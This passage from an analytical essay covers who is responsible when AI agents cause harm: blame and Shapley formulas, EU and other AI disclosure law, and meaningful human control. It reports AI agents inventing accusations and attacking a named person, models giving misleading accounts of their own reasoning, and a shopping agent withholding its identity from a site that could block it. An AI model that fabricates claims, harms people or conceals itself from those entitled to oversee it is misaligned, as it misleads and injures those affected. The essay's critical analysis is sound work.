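Nora's score therefore depends on a software setting, although she was equally careless either way. That makes sense if the score measures how much her approval mattered, but not if it measures how badly she behaved. Chockler and Halpern admit that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the score. They also point out that the law does not always divide responsibility this way. If two people's rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment and either rock would have broken it, each throw scores 1/2. But under the American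 doctrine of joint and several liability, the owner can recover the full $100 from one thrower if the other cannot pay.

### What the operator believed

A score of 1 does not reflect what Nora could have known, so Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which takes knowledge into account. To calculate it, we list the situations a person considered possible before acting, work out her degree of responsibility in each, and average the results, weighted by how likely she thought each situation was. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, knowing that only one rifle holds a live bullet but not which. The marksman who fired the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

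If Nora thought there was a 5% chance that the post was false, her blame for not checking it is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05. If someone had warned her that the agent invents accusations and she had put the chance at 40%, her blame would be 0.4. Both figures assume that a check would have caught the false claim. If she thought a check would catch only half of such claims, the figures fall to 0.025 and 0.2.

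Strangely, the more careless Nora thinks the second approver is, the less she is to blame here for her own carelessness. If she was sure that Sam would approve anything, her blame for approving the post drops from 0.05 to 0.025, because her refusal would probably have made no difference.

#### Actual or reasonable belief?

If Nora never considered that the agent might be wrong, her degree of blame is 0. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case, in which a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 given what he believed. A lawyer might reply that the danger was well documented, so he should have known about it and measured the patient's blood pressure. His degree of blame is high if it is calculated from what he would have believed had he done so.

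Which beliefs should count depends on what we want to find out. We need to know what Nora actually believed to decide whether she meant to deceive anyone, but to decide whether she was careless, we should use what a reasonable operator would have believed. Otherwise, people could lower their blame by not reading warnings. We can't use the formula to work out whether a reasonable operator would have estimated 5% or 40%. Test results for the model would help, but we would still have to decide how much an amateur blogger ought to know about them.

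*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) applies a similar standard to the AI system. It considers systems that decide most cases alone and flag uncertain ones for a person. If the person decides a flagged case wrongly, the person is responsible. If the system wrongly decides a case it did not flag, the system and whoever designed the flagging are responsible, even if the person would have made the same mistake. Flagging such a case would still have led to a wrong decision, so the rule assigns responsibility for what the system should have done, whether or not doing it would have changed the outcome.

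#### The cost of checking

The degree of blame also does not account for how hard it would have been to act differently. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) therefore starts with how much the action raised the probability of harm compared with each alternative, and reduces that amount if the alternative would have required a greater sacrifice. Someone who could have saved another person only by dying is hardly to blame for not doing so.

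Suppose Nora believes that an unchecked post has a 40% chance of being false and a checked one 4%, so not checking raises the probability of harm by 0.36. If a check takes 45 minutes, we multiply 0.36 by (N − 45)/N, where we choose N to reflect how much the time required should excuse not checking. With N = 60 her blameworthiness is 0.09, and with N = 90 it is 0.18. A court using this formula would first have to choose N, which largely amounts to deciding how much trouble Nora should have taken.

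### Shares that add up

Dividing a bill requires shares that add up to a fixed total. The usual tool is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) applies it to a collision between two self-driving cars at a snowy junction, where neither car braked. If they had braked, the first car would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. Even if both had braked, they would have collided with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. That risk was unavoidable, which leaves 0.88 to divide between the two cars.

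To find the first car's share, we start with both cars braking and switch them to their actual behaviour one at a time. If the first car switches before the second, its switch raises the probability of a crash from 0.12 to 0.6. If it switches after the second, the probability rises from 0.2 to 1. The first car's share is the average of the two increases, 0.64, and the same calculation gives the second car 0.24. The first car gets the larger share because it was better able to stop. Mu and Najib do not claim to have formalised moral responsibility.

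For Nora's post, the two methods give quite different results:

| Arrangement | AI agent: 1/(k + 1) / Shapley | Nora: 1/(k + 1) / Shapley | Sam: 1/(k + 1) / Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora alone could have stopped the post | 1 / 1/2 | 1 / 1/2 | – |
| Either approval releases the post | 1 / 2/3 | 1/2 / 1/6 | 1/2 / 1/6 |
| The post needs both approvals | 1 / 1/3 | 1 / 1/3 | 1 / 1/3 |

Adding Sam as an alternative approver cuts Nora's Shapley share from a half to a sixth and raises the software's to two thirds, although the actions of both stayed the same. If a court divided damages this way, the driver would not receive two thirds of his compensation unless somebody was required to pay the software's share.

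Other formulas have different drawbacks. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) shows that the Shapley value does not reliably give parties an incentive to perform better, and that a related measure, the Banzhaf index, can assign them too much blame. The method it proposes avoids both problems but leaves some blame unexplained. Choosing a formula therefore means deciding which of these faults matters least.

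### How much did the person add?

The methods so far look back at a single harm. A company designing a review process may instead want to know how much its reviewers will influence decisions in general. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure this with entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome we already know for certain has an entropy of 0. When a person makes the final decision after seeing a recommendation, their formula is:

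human share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

H(Z) is our uncertainty about the final decision, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the system's recommendation. The person's share is 0 if the recommendation lets us predict every decision, because the person then adds nothing, and 1 if the recommendation doesn't help us predict the decision at all.

Suppose an AI system recommends publishing half of Nora's drafts and holding back the rest, and she overrules it equally often in both directions.

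| How Nora treats the recommendations | Her share |
|---|---|
| Always follows them | 0 |
| Overrules 1 in 100 | 0.08 |
| Overrules 1 in 10 | 0.47 |
| Ignores them and tosses a coin | 1 |
| Always does the opposite | 0 |

The last two rows show that the formula measures how independent her decisions are of the system's advice, not how good they are, since a reviewer who decides by tossing a coin gets the highest possible score.

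Douer and Meyer apply the formula to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, with an operator who always makes the final decision. They assume the operator is perfectly rational and knows how accurate the system is. When the system is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets apart, the operator's share falls below 20%, because it is rational to follow the more accurate system. They conclude that giving a person the final decision does not guarantee that person much influence. The operator's share rises again if the operator and the system's designers disagree strongly about how bad different mistakes are.

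A real reviewer's low share is ambiguous. Nora may follow every recommendation because the system is better than she is, or because she never reads the drafts. Her share is 0 in both cases, but only the first explanation would tend to excuse her. The formula also requires her behaviour to be stable over time, so it suits a bank making thousands of similar loan decisions better than a single blog post.

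### The Accountability Horizon

Could some harms leave responsibility that no formula can assign? Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that this happens once AI agents are independent enough. They set four requirements, or axioms, for dividing responsibility among people and AI agents:

1. Attributability: only a party whose action affected the outcome can have a share.
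2. Foreseeability bound: no party's share can exceed the probability it could have assigned to the outcome when it acted.
3. Non-vacuity: at least one party's share must reach some fixed minimum.
4. Completeness: the shares must add up to 1.

The theorem applies only if people and AI agents form a feedback loop, in which each party's output influences the next party and eventually influences the first again. MJ Rathbun and its operator were in such a loop, because the agent reported comments on its work and the operator answered. The theorem does not apply if a person reviews the agent's output but the agent never adapts to the reviews.

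The AI agents in the loop must also be sufficiently autonomous. For each AI agent, Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply two quantities between 0 and 1: how likely the agent is to do things its supervisor would not approve, and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Λ is the lowest product among the AI agents in the loop. If the smallest loop has n members, the four axioms conflict whenever Λ is greater than 1 − 1/n.

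The proof starts with an outcome that only members of the loop affect, so by the first axiom only they can have a share. According to the proof, none of them can foresee this outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ, which limits each share to that amount. With two members and Λ = 0.6, each can have at most 0.4, for a total of 0.8. Completeness requires the shares to add up to 1, so a fifth of the responsibility is left over. The contradiction does not depend on the third axiom.

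#### How much the assumptions carry

The argument depends mostly on the second axiom, which puts a very low cap on the responsibility of people who take small risks with other people's lives. If a drunk driver had a one in a thousand chance of killing somebody on the way home and did so, the driver's share would be at most 0.001. Almost all the responsibility would be left unassigned, even though no AI or feedback loop was involved. Tibebu and Shemtaga also argue that an acceptable division always exists below their threshold, but this assumes that the parties' caps add up to at least 1. That assumption fails for rare harms, so the axioms can conflict below the threshold as well as above it.

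The step from autonomy to poor foresight is also doubtful. An AI agent's independence makes it harder for Nora to tell which posts will be false, but she may still know that most of them will be. If it invents something in 19 posts out of 20, she can be 95% confident that the next one will contain a falsehood, even without knowing what the agent believes. The proof outline relies on an invalid step from how little she can learn about a particular case to how improbable she must think the outcome is.

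The theorem also assumes that outcomes have already been grouped into types. The limit for MJ Rathbun's operator could be almost 0 if the outcome is defined as attacking Scott Shambaugh, or nearly 1 if it is defined as offending somebody.

Tibebu and Shemtaga simulated 3,000 groups of people and AI agents and confirmed that the mathematics behaves as they expected. The simulations do not test whether the model describes real systems.

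#### Does sharing responsibility escape it?

The axioms already allow every member of the loop a share of responsibility, so dividing it among more people does not by itself avoid the contradiction. But the proof excludes everyone outside the loop on the grounds that they had no effect on the outcome. That is hard to accept when the person outside the loop is a developer who built the agent or a deployer who could have shut it down. If they count as having affected the outcome, they can have shares too, and the proof no longer works as it stands.

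Tibebu and Shemtaga also suggest assigning some of the responsibility to groups instead of individuals, but they leave the details for later work. They say the impossibility would disappear if we required only that the group as a whole caused the outcome. That would not help the driver much if the group consisted only of Nora and her software.

Joint and several liability avoids the problem more simply. It can make each wrongdoer liable for the whole loss, so it neither limits liability to the probability a person foresaw nor requires individual liabilities to add up to 1. The theorem shows that we cannot insist on both dividing responsibility completely and capping each person's share at what they could foresee. The cap seems the better requirement to give up.

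### Whose failure to act counts?

All these formulas need a list of the people and actions to consider. Like Nora, the company that hosts her blog and her sister, who knows the password, did not check the post. If either had read it and deleted it in time, they would have prevented the harm, so each of these omissions scores 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure, the same as Nora's. Nora's omission is different because she set the agent to work and it was her job to check what it published. We have to supply this norm about who should have acted before we can calculate anything useful.

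Bernstein argues in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility* that the leading theories of causation cannot capture the causal differences that matter when we judge people's contributions to an outcome. If she is right, a better formula of the same kind will not remove the need for such norms.

Asking what each person is responsible for may be more useful than asking how large their share is. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees describe a hiring committee that chooses between Ben and Alice, who both work on social choice theory, and Charlie, an econometrician. The vote is tied, and the chair chooses Ben. On their account, the member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the department hiring a social choice theorist, but not for it hiring a man. The member who voted for Charlie is partly responsible for it hiring a man, but not for it hiring a social choice theorist.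 They prove that, in a large class of group decisions where no one person can dictate the result, each feature of the outcome is guaranteed to have someone responsible for it only if different people may be responsible for different features.

Nora could similarly be responsible for publishing an accusation she had not read, and the developer for releasing software that publishes accusations without asking anyone. Numbers can help establish both faults. Tests could show how often the agent invents claims and how many of them a five-minute check would catch, and the interaction log could show whether anyone had warned her. If the tests found one false claim in every twenty posts and a quick check caught nearly all of them, Nora would struggle to argue that checking was pointless or too much trouble, whatever share of the responsibility a formula gave her.

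## Who must disclose the AI's part, and to whom?

Test results and an interaction log can help the driver only if he knows Nora exists. The letter from Ruth Calder gave him no reason to suspect that software had written any of it, or to look for anyone except Ruth. A duty to disclose the AI's part might not fix this, because he could learn all about the software and still not know whom to ask.

### Four things a persona can hide

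A persona can hide that an AI system had a part in its words, who operates it, whose position it expresses, and whether a person checked what it says. We rarely separate these facts because we seem to learn all of them from the signature on an ordinary letter.

Suppose Nora adds the line "Ruth Calder writes with the help of AI" to each letter. The firm now knows about the software, but the driver still has nobody to complain to. The firm also can't tell whether anyone believes the driver drank, or whether a person read the accusation before it went out.

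If Nora drops the persona and signs her own name without mentioning software, the driver knows whom to sue. But the firm will probably assume that she saw him that day, when she may not even have read the sentence. If she also wrote "I stand behind everything in this letter", the firm would know whose position the letter expresses but not whether she had checked it.

MJ Rathbun presented itself as an AI agent from the start, and Scott Shambaugh still couldn't find its operator. Desai and Riedl imagine someone who has software write 100,000 posts with a false story about a politician and make them appear to come from many people. If every post carried an AI label, readers still wouldn't know that one person was behind them all.

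### Why the duty falls on the operator

The argument for placing the duty on the operator starts from the fact that people treat a message differently depending on who they think is speaking. The removal firm took Ruth's letter seriously partly because it came from a campaigner who seemed to have a reputation to lose. People who deal with an agent likewise need to know who is behind it. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, call this the disclosure problem. They think computer scientists have neglected it because the field's standard model includes the user and the software but not the people the software deals with.

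If reliance alone were enough to require disclosure, writers would have to disclose too much, since readers may also be influenced by a writer's age or accent. The argument should be limited to facts that the audience reasonably relies on in deciding what to do, where the speaker ought to realise this. That would include a firm deciding whether to suspend someone. It would not include someone reading the washing instructions for a jumper, who only cares whether they are right.

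The AI system cannot owe a duty to disclose, because it has nothing to lose by breaking it. It can output "I am an AI", but its accounts of its own work are unreliable. Cheong and colleagues cite experiments in which models gave plausible explanations for their answers that left out what had actually influenced them.

The operator can also meet the duty with the least effort. Nora needs only one sentence to say that she runs the account and has read the letter. The developer may be able to tell that its model produced the text, but it would have to investigate to find out whether Nora read or believes it.

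A disclosure takes little effort to write, but it can lose the writer a good deal of trust. Operators who set out to deceive will also ignore a duty to disclose, as the people behind the Russian and Iranian campaigns surely would have. A legal duty would at least let a court penalise them for concealing the AI's part without proof that any particular statement was false.

### Ghostwriters, leaflets and spell-checkers

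Politicians deliver speeches that other people wrote, and hardly anyone considers this deceptive. Audiences know about the custom, and the politician adopts the speech and takes the consequences. An AI ghostwriter need not be different. If Nora has read a letter, believes it and signs it, the firm loses little by not knowing that software chose some of the words. (Jianwei Xun was not a case of ordinary ghostwriting, because there was no Xun to adopt the book.)

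The comparison fails when the audience cares that the person did the work herself, as with a condolence letter or a student's essay. It also fails for testimony. If Nora's letter says "I saw the driver stumble", the firm relies on her memory, and her taking responsibility for the sentence cannot replace that memory.

Anonymous speech is a harder case for disclosure rules. In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets in Ohio opposing a school tax, and the state fined her $100 because some of them did not carry her name. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court held that Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign literature violated the right to free speech. She had signed those leaflets "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", which implied a group, although she wrote them on her own.

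A general duty to publish the operator's name would hurt whistle-blowers and dissidents. But an anonymous writer can still say that she used AI, that the opinions are hers and that she checked the facts. She could also leave her name with a publisher who would reveal it only if a court ordered it. This would help someone like the driver, but the name could leak, or a government could demand it for bad reasons.

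Trivial help should not need disclosure, because readers would soon ignore AI labels if every email with a corrected comma carried one. Disclosure should depend on whether the AI changed what the message claims, or supplied something the audience would assume came from the person, and not on how much text it changed. The software that polished Nora's letter changed only a few words, but the edited letter accused a man of drunkenness. Nora thought the changes were only stylistic, so operators must read the text to know whether they have anything to disclose.

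### When developers and platforms should share the duty

Developers should share the duty to disclose when they can disclose something that operators would easily leave out. A company that builds a marker into its image generator labels the images of millions of users. Agent software should also identify itself by default, since its operator may be asleep when the software first writes to a stranger. But people can strip out markers or modify free software, and no marker can show whether anybody checked the content.

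Platforms can see things that no reader can, such as five hundred accounts with the same payment card. They should share the duty to disclose when the harm comes from the number of accounts, or when nobody can reach the operator. Making them guess from a text's style whether a person used AI would be riskier, because they would sometimes label people's own writing as a machine's. Reddit would probably have struggled to guess correctly, since the Zurich team posted comments there for months without disclosing the AI's part.

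### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Its Article 50 divides the duty to disclose between "providers", roughly the developers of AI systems, and "deployers", who use the systems under their own authority. The rules in this table come from the official text in the European Commission's *Article 50*.

| Paragraph | Who owes the duty | What they must do | Main exceptions |
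|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provider | Design a system that interacts directly with people so that they are told it is AI | This is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person |
| 2 | Provider | Mark generated sound, images, video and text so that software can detect them | Help with standard editing; output that does not substantially change the user's input or its meaning |
| 3 | Deployer | Tell people when a system reads their emotions or categorises them by their bodies | Uses the law permits for detecting crime |
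| 4, deep fakes | Deployer | Disclose that the image, sound or video is artificial | Evidently artistic or satirical works need only a discreet notice |
| 4, text | Deployer | Disclose that AI generated or altered a text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | A person reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility |

Systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime are exempt from the other duties too, with some limits. Under paragraph 5, the information must be clear and must reach people no later than their first contact with the system or its output. A notice buried in the terms of use does not count, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). Paragraph 6 leaves other disclosure laws in place. Paragraph 7 provides for codes of practice,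 which companies can follow to show that they comply with paragraphs 2 and 4.

Most of Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026). An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave developers whose systems were already on the market by that date until 2 December 2026 to start marking output, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). That extension has now expired, so all the duties are in force.

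#### AI agents that write to strangers

Paragraph 1 requires only that people learn they are dealing with an AI system. In its guidelines, the Commission also expects developers to design AI agents, such as those that negotiate contracts or manage correspondence, to disclose on whose behalf they are acting. If a developer cannot predict whom an agent will contact, it should instruct the agent to identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to meet a person.

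This would have told Shambaugh much more than an AI label, but a developer could object that the article does not mention it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. The Commission approved their content in July 2026, but its cover note, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), delayed their application until they were formally adopted in all languages. By November, the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) described them as adopted and offered 22 translations.

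The duty to disclose disappears if a person properly reviews the AI's reply and sends it as the main correspondent. It remains if someone merely could have stepped in. Nora's delegated letter would therefore need to identify both her and the software, and the software's developer would have to make this possible. Her proposed letter would not need to, because she posted it herself. The letters from Ruth would need the disclosure unless Nora read and sent them.

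#### Marks that only machines can read

The markings required by paragraph 2 do not have to be visible to readers. The firm would need suitable software to detect one in Nora's letter, and printing the letter might remove it. Her polished letter is a borderline case for the editing exception, since the software did what looks like standard editing but changed the meaning. Some output, including source code, needs no mark, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act*.

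#### A responsible person instead of a label

The exception for published text requires an accountable person instead of a label. A newspaper may publish an AI-written article without disclosing that AI wrote it, provided that someone has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

The Commission interprets the review strictly. Someone with relevant knowledge must examine the substance and at least check the facts. Correcting grammar, having an editorial policy or giving quick approval is not enough. If an AI system makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off, the exception no longer applies. The person or company with editorial responsibility must bear ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and readers should be able to find their name and contact details easily.

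The driver would probably welcome this exchange. If a newspaper had published the accusation, a named editor would be much more useful to him than the words "generated by AI". Ordinary readers benefit less, because they can see the editor's name but not whether the editor checked that article or whether AI had any part in it.

The publisher first judges whether its own review was good enough, and it has a reason to be generous, since it would otherwise have to add a label that may put readers off. Ars Technica printed quotations that an AI tool had made up, and would have had trouble showing that anyone had checked them against a source.

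The exception does not cover deep fakes. An editor can take responsibility for an article's claims, but a cloned voice misleads listeners about who spoke, no matter how carefully the editor reviewed the recording.

#### Who is outside the rules?

Article 50 does not cover many of the people whose personas are hardest to trace. Private individuals have no duties as deployers when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The Commission's examples include someone who makes deep fakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media. That person does not have a deployer's duty to label the deep fakes, though other laws still apply.

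Nora would therefore probably not have to provide a label, even if Ruth had a blog. MJ Rathbun's operator, who described the agent as a social experiment, might also have been exempt. Article 50 applies to free and open-source systems, but someone who publishes only a component, such as a model or a tool, has no duty under it.

If an organisation hires an agency to make an advertisement expressing the organisation's position, but has no say in how the agency uses AI, only the agency is a deployer. Platforms that only pass on other people's content are not deployers either, although the Commission strongly encourages them to preserve labels.

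Anyone can complain to the authorities about a breach, but the driver would receive none of the money from any fine. Fines can reach €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is more, with lower limits for small firms.

### California and China

California's bot disclosure law, which took effect in 2019, puts the duty to disclose on the person who uses the bot. It applies only when that person intends to mislead somebody in California about the bot's artificial identity, in order to deceive them about the content of its messages and influence a sale or a vote. The person using the bot can avoid liability by clearly disclosing that it is a bot.

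The law was a sensible response to automated spam, but it is poorly suited to hybrid agents. It defines a bot as an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, not the result of a person. Nora and her software probably would not meet this definition, because she wrote some of Ruth's letters and had a hand in most of the others. The law does not cover MJ Rathbun either, because that agent admitted to being an AI and was not trying to sell anything or win an election.

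The state's later AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025, requires large developers to put hidden markers in AI-generated images, video and sound, but not in text. From January 2027, large platforms are due to show users the information in these markers.

China has gone much further in making platforms responsible. Its *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, which took effect in September 2025, require visible labels on many kinds of AI content and hidden labels in the file's metadata. The hidden label includes the AI service provider's name or code. Users must declare AI content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label.

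Platforms must check the metadata and add their own notice. If the metadata identifies the content as AI-generated, the platform labels it that way. If only the user has declared it, the platform warns that AI may have generated it. If the platform finds only traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected. This last label catches people who don't disclose their use of AI, but it also exposes people who wrote every word themselves to public suspicion. A service may supply content without a visible label if a user asks, but it must explain the user's own duties and keep a record for at least six months.

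Chinese law also requires users of many online services to register under their real identities. The driver would therefore be more likely to find an operator in China than in California, but so would an official who disliked what the operator had written. Neither country's AI label includes the operator's name or shows whether a person checked the content.

### Must an AI agent identify itself to a website?

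These laws mostly protect people who read, watch or listen, but AI agents also deal with websites. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports that Amazon's terms of service require AI agents to identify themselves. They can do this through a user-agent string, a short line of text that identifies a browser to a website.

Perplexity chose not to send a text string that would have shown Amazon when its shopping agent was active. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), that choice was central to the dispute because the string would have allowed Amazon to block the agent. The companies also disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed its string after Amazon first blocked the agent.

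The agent runs in the customer's browser. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the shop. Perplexity compared this to a browser filling in a customer's address at the checkout. Amazon replied that the agent acted autonomously and that Perplexity's servers directed it. In its August ruling, the Ninth Circuit treated the visit as the customer's. The anti-hacking law punishes "whoever" gains access without authorisation, and the court said the agent was a tool, not a person.

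Amazon's latest challenge to the ruling failed on 10 September, MediaPost reported, and the case has gone back to the district court. The court's reasoning about access does not establish that AI agents may conceal what they are. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* suggests that companies may now rely more on their terms of service.

This could put the duty on the wrong person. The customer has agreed to Amazon's terms and operates the agent, but Perplexity decides what the agent sends to websites, and most customers have never heard of a user-agent string. If the duty should fall on whoever can disclose the AI's part most easily, it should fall on the developer rather than the operator.

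It is less clear whether Amazon is entitled to the information. A shop may need to know when software is browsing so that it can prevent fraud or avoid overloading its servers. But Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025 and could use the information to shut out a competitor. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broader reading of the hacking laws, according to the Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. It would be reasonable to require agents to identify themselves and to decide separately when a shop may turn them away.

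Article 50 of the EU's AI Act would often leave open who must disclose the AI's part, and to whom. Paragraph 1 protects people, and the Commission excludes exchanges between machines when the output is not meant to reach a person. An agent that negotiates with a shop's staff must identify itself, but one that only clicks through the shop's pages may not have to.

### What honesty costs

A duty to disclose AI use is harder to enforce when disclosure reduces trust. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) compared reactions to people who disclosed using AI with reactions to people who did not, in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor about 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Trust fell by about 18% among investors judging a company that used AI in its advertising, and by about 20% among clients judging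 a graphic designer who used AI.

Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to a sense that using AI was not a legitimate way to do the job. Trust fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and however it was worded, even when it mentioned that a person had reviewed the work. But it fell further when somebody else exposed the use of AI than when the person admitted it.

Disclosing that a caller is a chatbot can reduce a business's sales. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. Undisclosed chatbots sold as well as proficient human workers. When the chatbot identified itself at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers thought the disclosed chatbot was less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although the calls followed a tightly structured script.

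#### Do labels make messages less persuasive?

Disclosure seems to harm political messages much less. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some participants read that an AI system had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label.

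The messages shifted people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average, with no significant difference between the labels. About 95% of participants who saw a label believed it, so they had not overlooked it. The AI label also did not significantly change how accurate they thought the message was or how willing they were to share it.

In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), Altay and Gilardi ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An AI label made people consider a headline less accurate and less worth sharing, even when the headline was true or written by a person. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. It arose mainly because readers assumed that the AI had written everything without supervision.

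The difference may arise because people can assess an argument about student athletes for themselves but must take a headline largely on trust. If so, a label would matter more for the accusation against the driver than for Ruth's opinions about removal companies. This is a guess, though, because nobody in these experiments was deciding whether to suspend a real employee.

#### The incentive to conceal

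Together, these effects create a bad incentive, because labels may do the most harm to the operators we have the least reason to worry about. A professor or designer who discloses AI help loses trust, while an anonymous propagandist who complies with a labelling law may persuade almost as many people as before and has little reputation to lose.

Someone deciding whether to conceal AI help can compare how much trust they would lose by admitting it with how much they would lose if caught. Suppose a designer would lose 20 points of trust by disclosing the help and 30 by being exposed. The designer then loses less trust on average by concealing it, unless the chance of exposure is above two thirds. That chance may be far lower for a short text, since AI detectors make mistakes and perhaps nobody else saw the designer at work.

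A fine would make concealment less attractive, but only where regulators can detect it. More disclosure might also reduce the trust people lose by admitting that they used AI. In *AI-Mediated Communication* (2019), Jakesch, French and colleagues asked people to judge the profiles of Airbnb hosts. When participants believed that AI had written all the profiles, they trusted the hosts about as much as when they believed people had written them. When they thought the profiles were a mixture, they distrusted hosts whom they suspected of using AI. If everyone disclosed, admitting to AI help might no longer single anybody out. Schilke and Reimann's results are less encouraging, because making disclosure compulsory did not remove the loss of trust in their experiments. But judging one person who has to disclose is not the same as living where everyone discloses.

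More specific labels could also help. Some readers take "AI-generated" to mean that nobody supervised the text. They would learn more from a note that AI translated an interview and the reporter checked the translation, though the note may still reduce trust in the reporter.

The EU's exception for reviewed text lets publishers omit the AI label if an editor checks the article and accepts responsibility for it. This gives publishers a reason to check articles, but unless regulators ask for evidence, those that only pretend to check benefit just as much. A publisher that wants to rely on the exception should therefore keep a dated record of who checked which claims, against what sources, and what the AI changed afterwards.

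## What oversight does the person owe, and when does it only shift the blame?

An editor can approve an article without reading it, and the publisher's records can still show her approval. Many plans for supervising AI agents rely on the same kind of approval, requiring a person to click before the software acts. If that person can't judge or change the action, their approval mostly gives other people someone to blame.

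### Two tests for meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Many governments agreed that people should keep such control, but nobody had explained in detail what it was. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for it, tracking and tracing. They argue that being "in the loop" is not enough. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but has too little information and too few options to control anything.

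Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons relevant to the situation and to the facts they depend on. We can test this by asking what the system would have done if the facts had been different. One image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies without a mistake, but only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A system can therefore get every case right so far and still fail to track what matters.

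The reasons may belong to anyone involved, including designers and legislators, and they may be bad. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, which is partly why we can blame her.

Tracing requires at least one person, among those who design or use the system, who understands or is in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that there is a responsibility gap if programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon because of poor training. In that case, nobody meets both requirements.

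The understanding that makes a person responsible can come well before the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving.

### An operator who approves everything

Suppose Nora's AI agent asks for her approval before every step, and she clicks "approve" each time without reading, including for the complaint with the false claim about the driver.

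Nora's approvals fail the tracking test, because she would have clicked whether the letter was entirely true or accused the driver of murder. The arrangement might still pass if the software filtered out unsupported accusations, since it would then respond to its designers' reasons, but Nora would have contributed nothing to that result.

The letter traces back to Nora if she knew that AI systems invent claims and that people would hold her to whatever her account sent, because she then meets both requirements. Like the drunk driver, she gave up control earlier, when she decided to stop reading. That decision put the agent outside meaningful human control, so the lack of control does not excuse her. She would have a better excuse if the developer had told her that the software verified every factual claim and she had no reason to doubt it. Some of the responsibility would then trace back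 to the developer.

Approving an agent's actions without checking them is in one way worse than openly letting it run unsupervised, because it leaves a record of checks that never took place.

### The moral crumple zone

Nora had control and gave it up, but other supervisors never have much control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares them to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. As the nearest human operators, they take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent, which protects the technological system.

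One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. News reports blamed human error. But the trouble had started with a clogged pipe that had been causing problems for weeks, and the managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor to deal with it.

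Elish does not deny that the operators were wrong to turn off the pumps, but she objects that people concentrated on their mistakes and so overlooked those who had designed the control room and run the plant. Someone in a moral crumple zone may deserve some blame, but gets more than their share.

Experiments suggest that people readily blame the nearest operator. *In the loop, out of sync* reports two studies, with 780 participants in total, about an AI system that wrongly gave a hospital patient low priority, and the patient then died. Participants judged a nurse about equally responsible whether the nurse had to authorise each of the system's decisions or only had to step in when necessary. Their ratings changed greatly only when the nurse had no part in the decisions.

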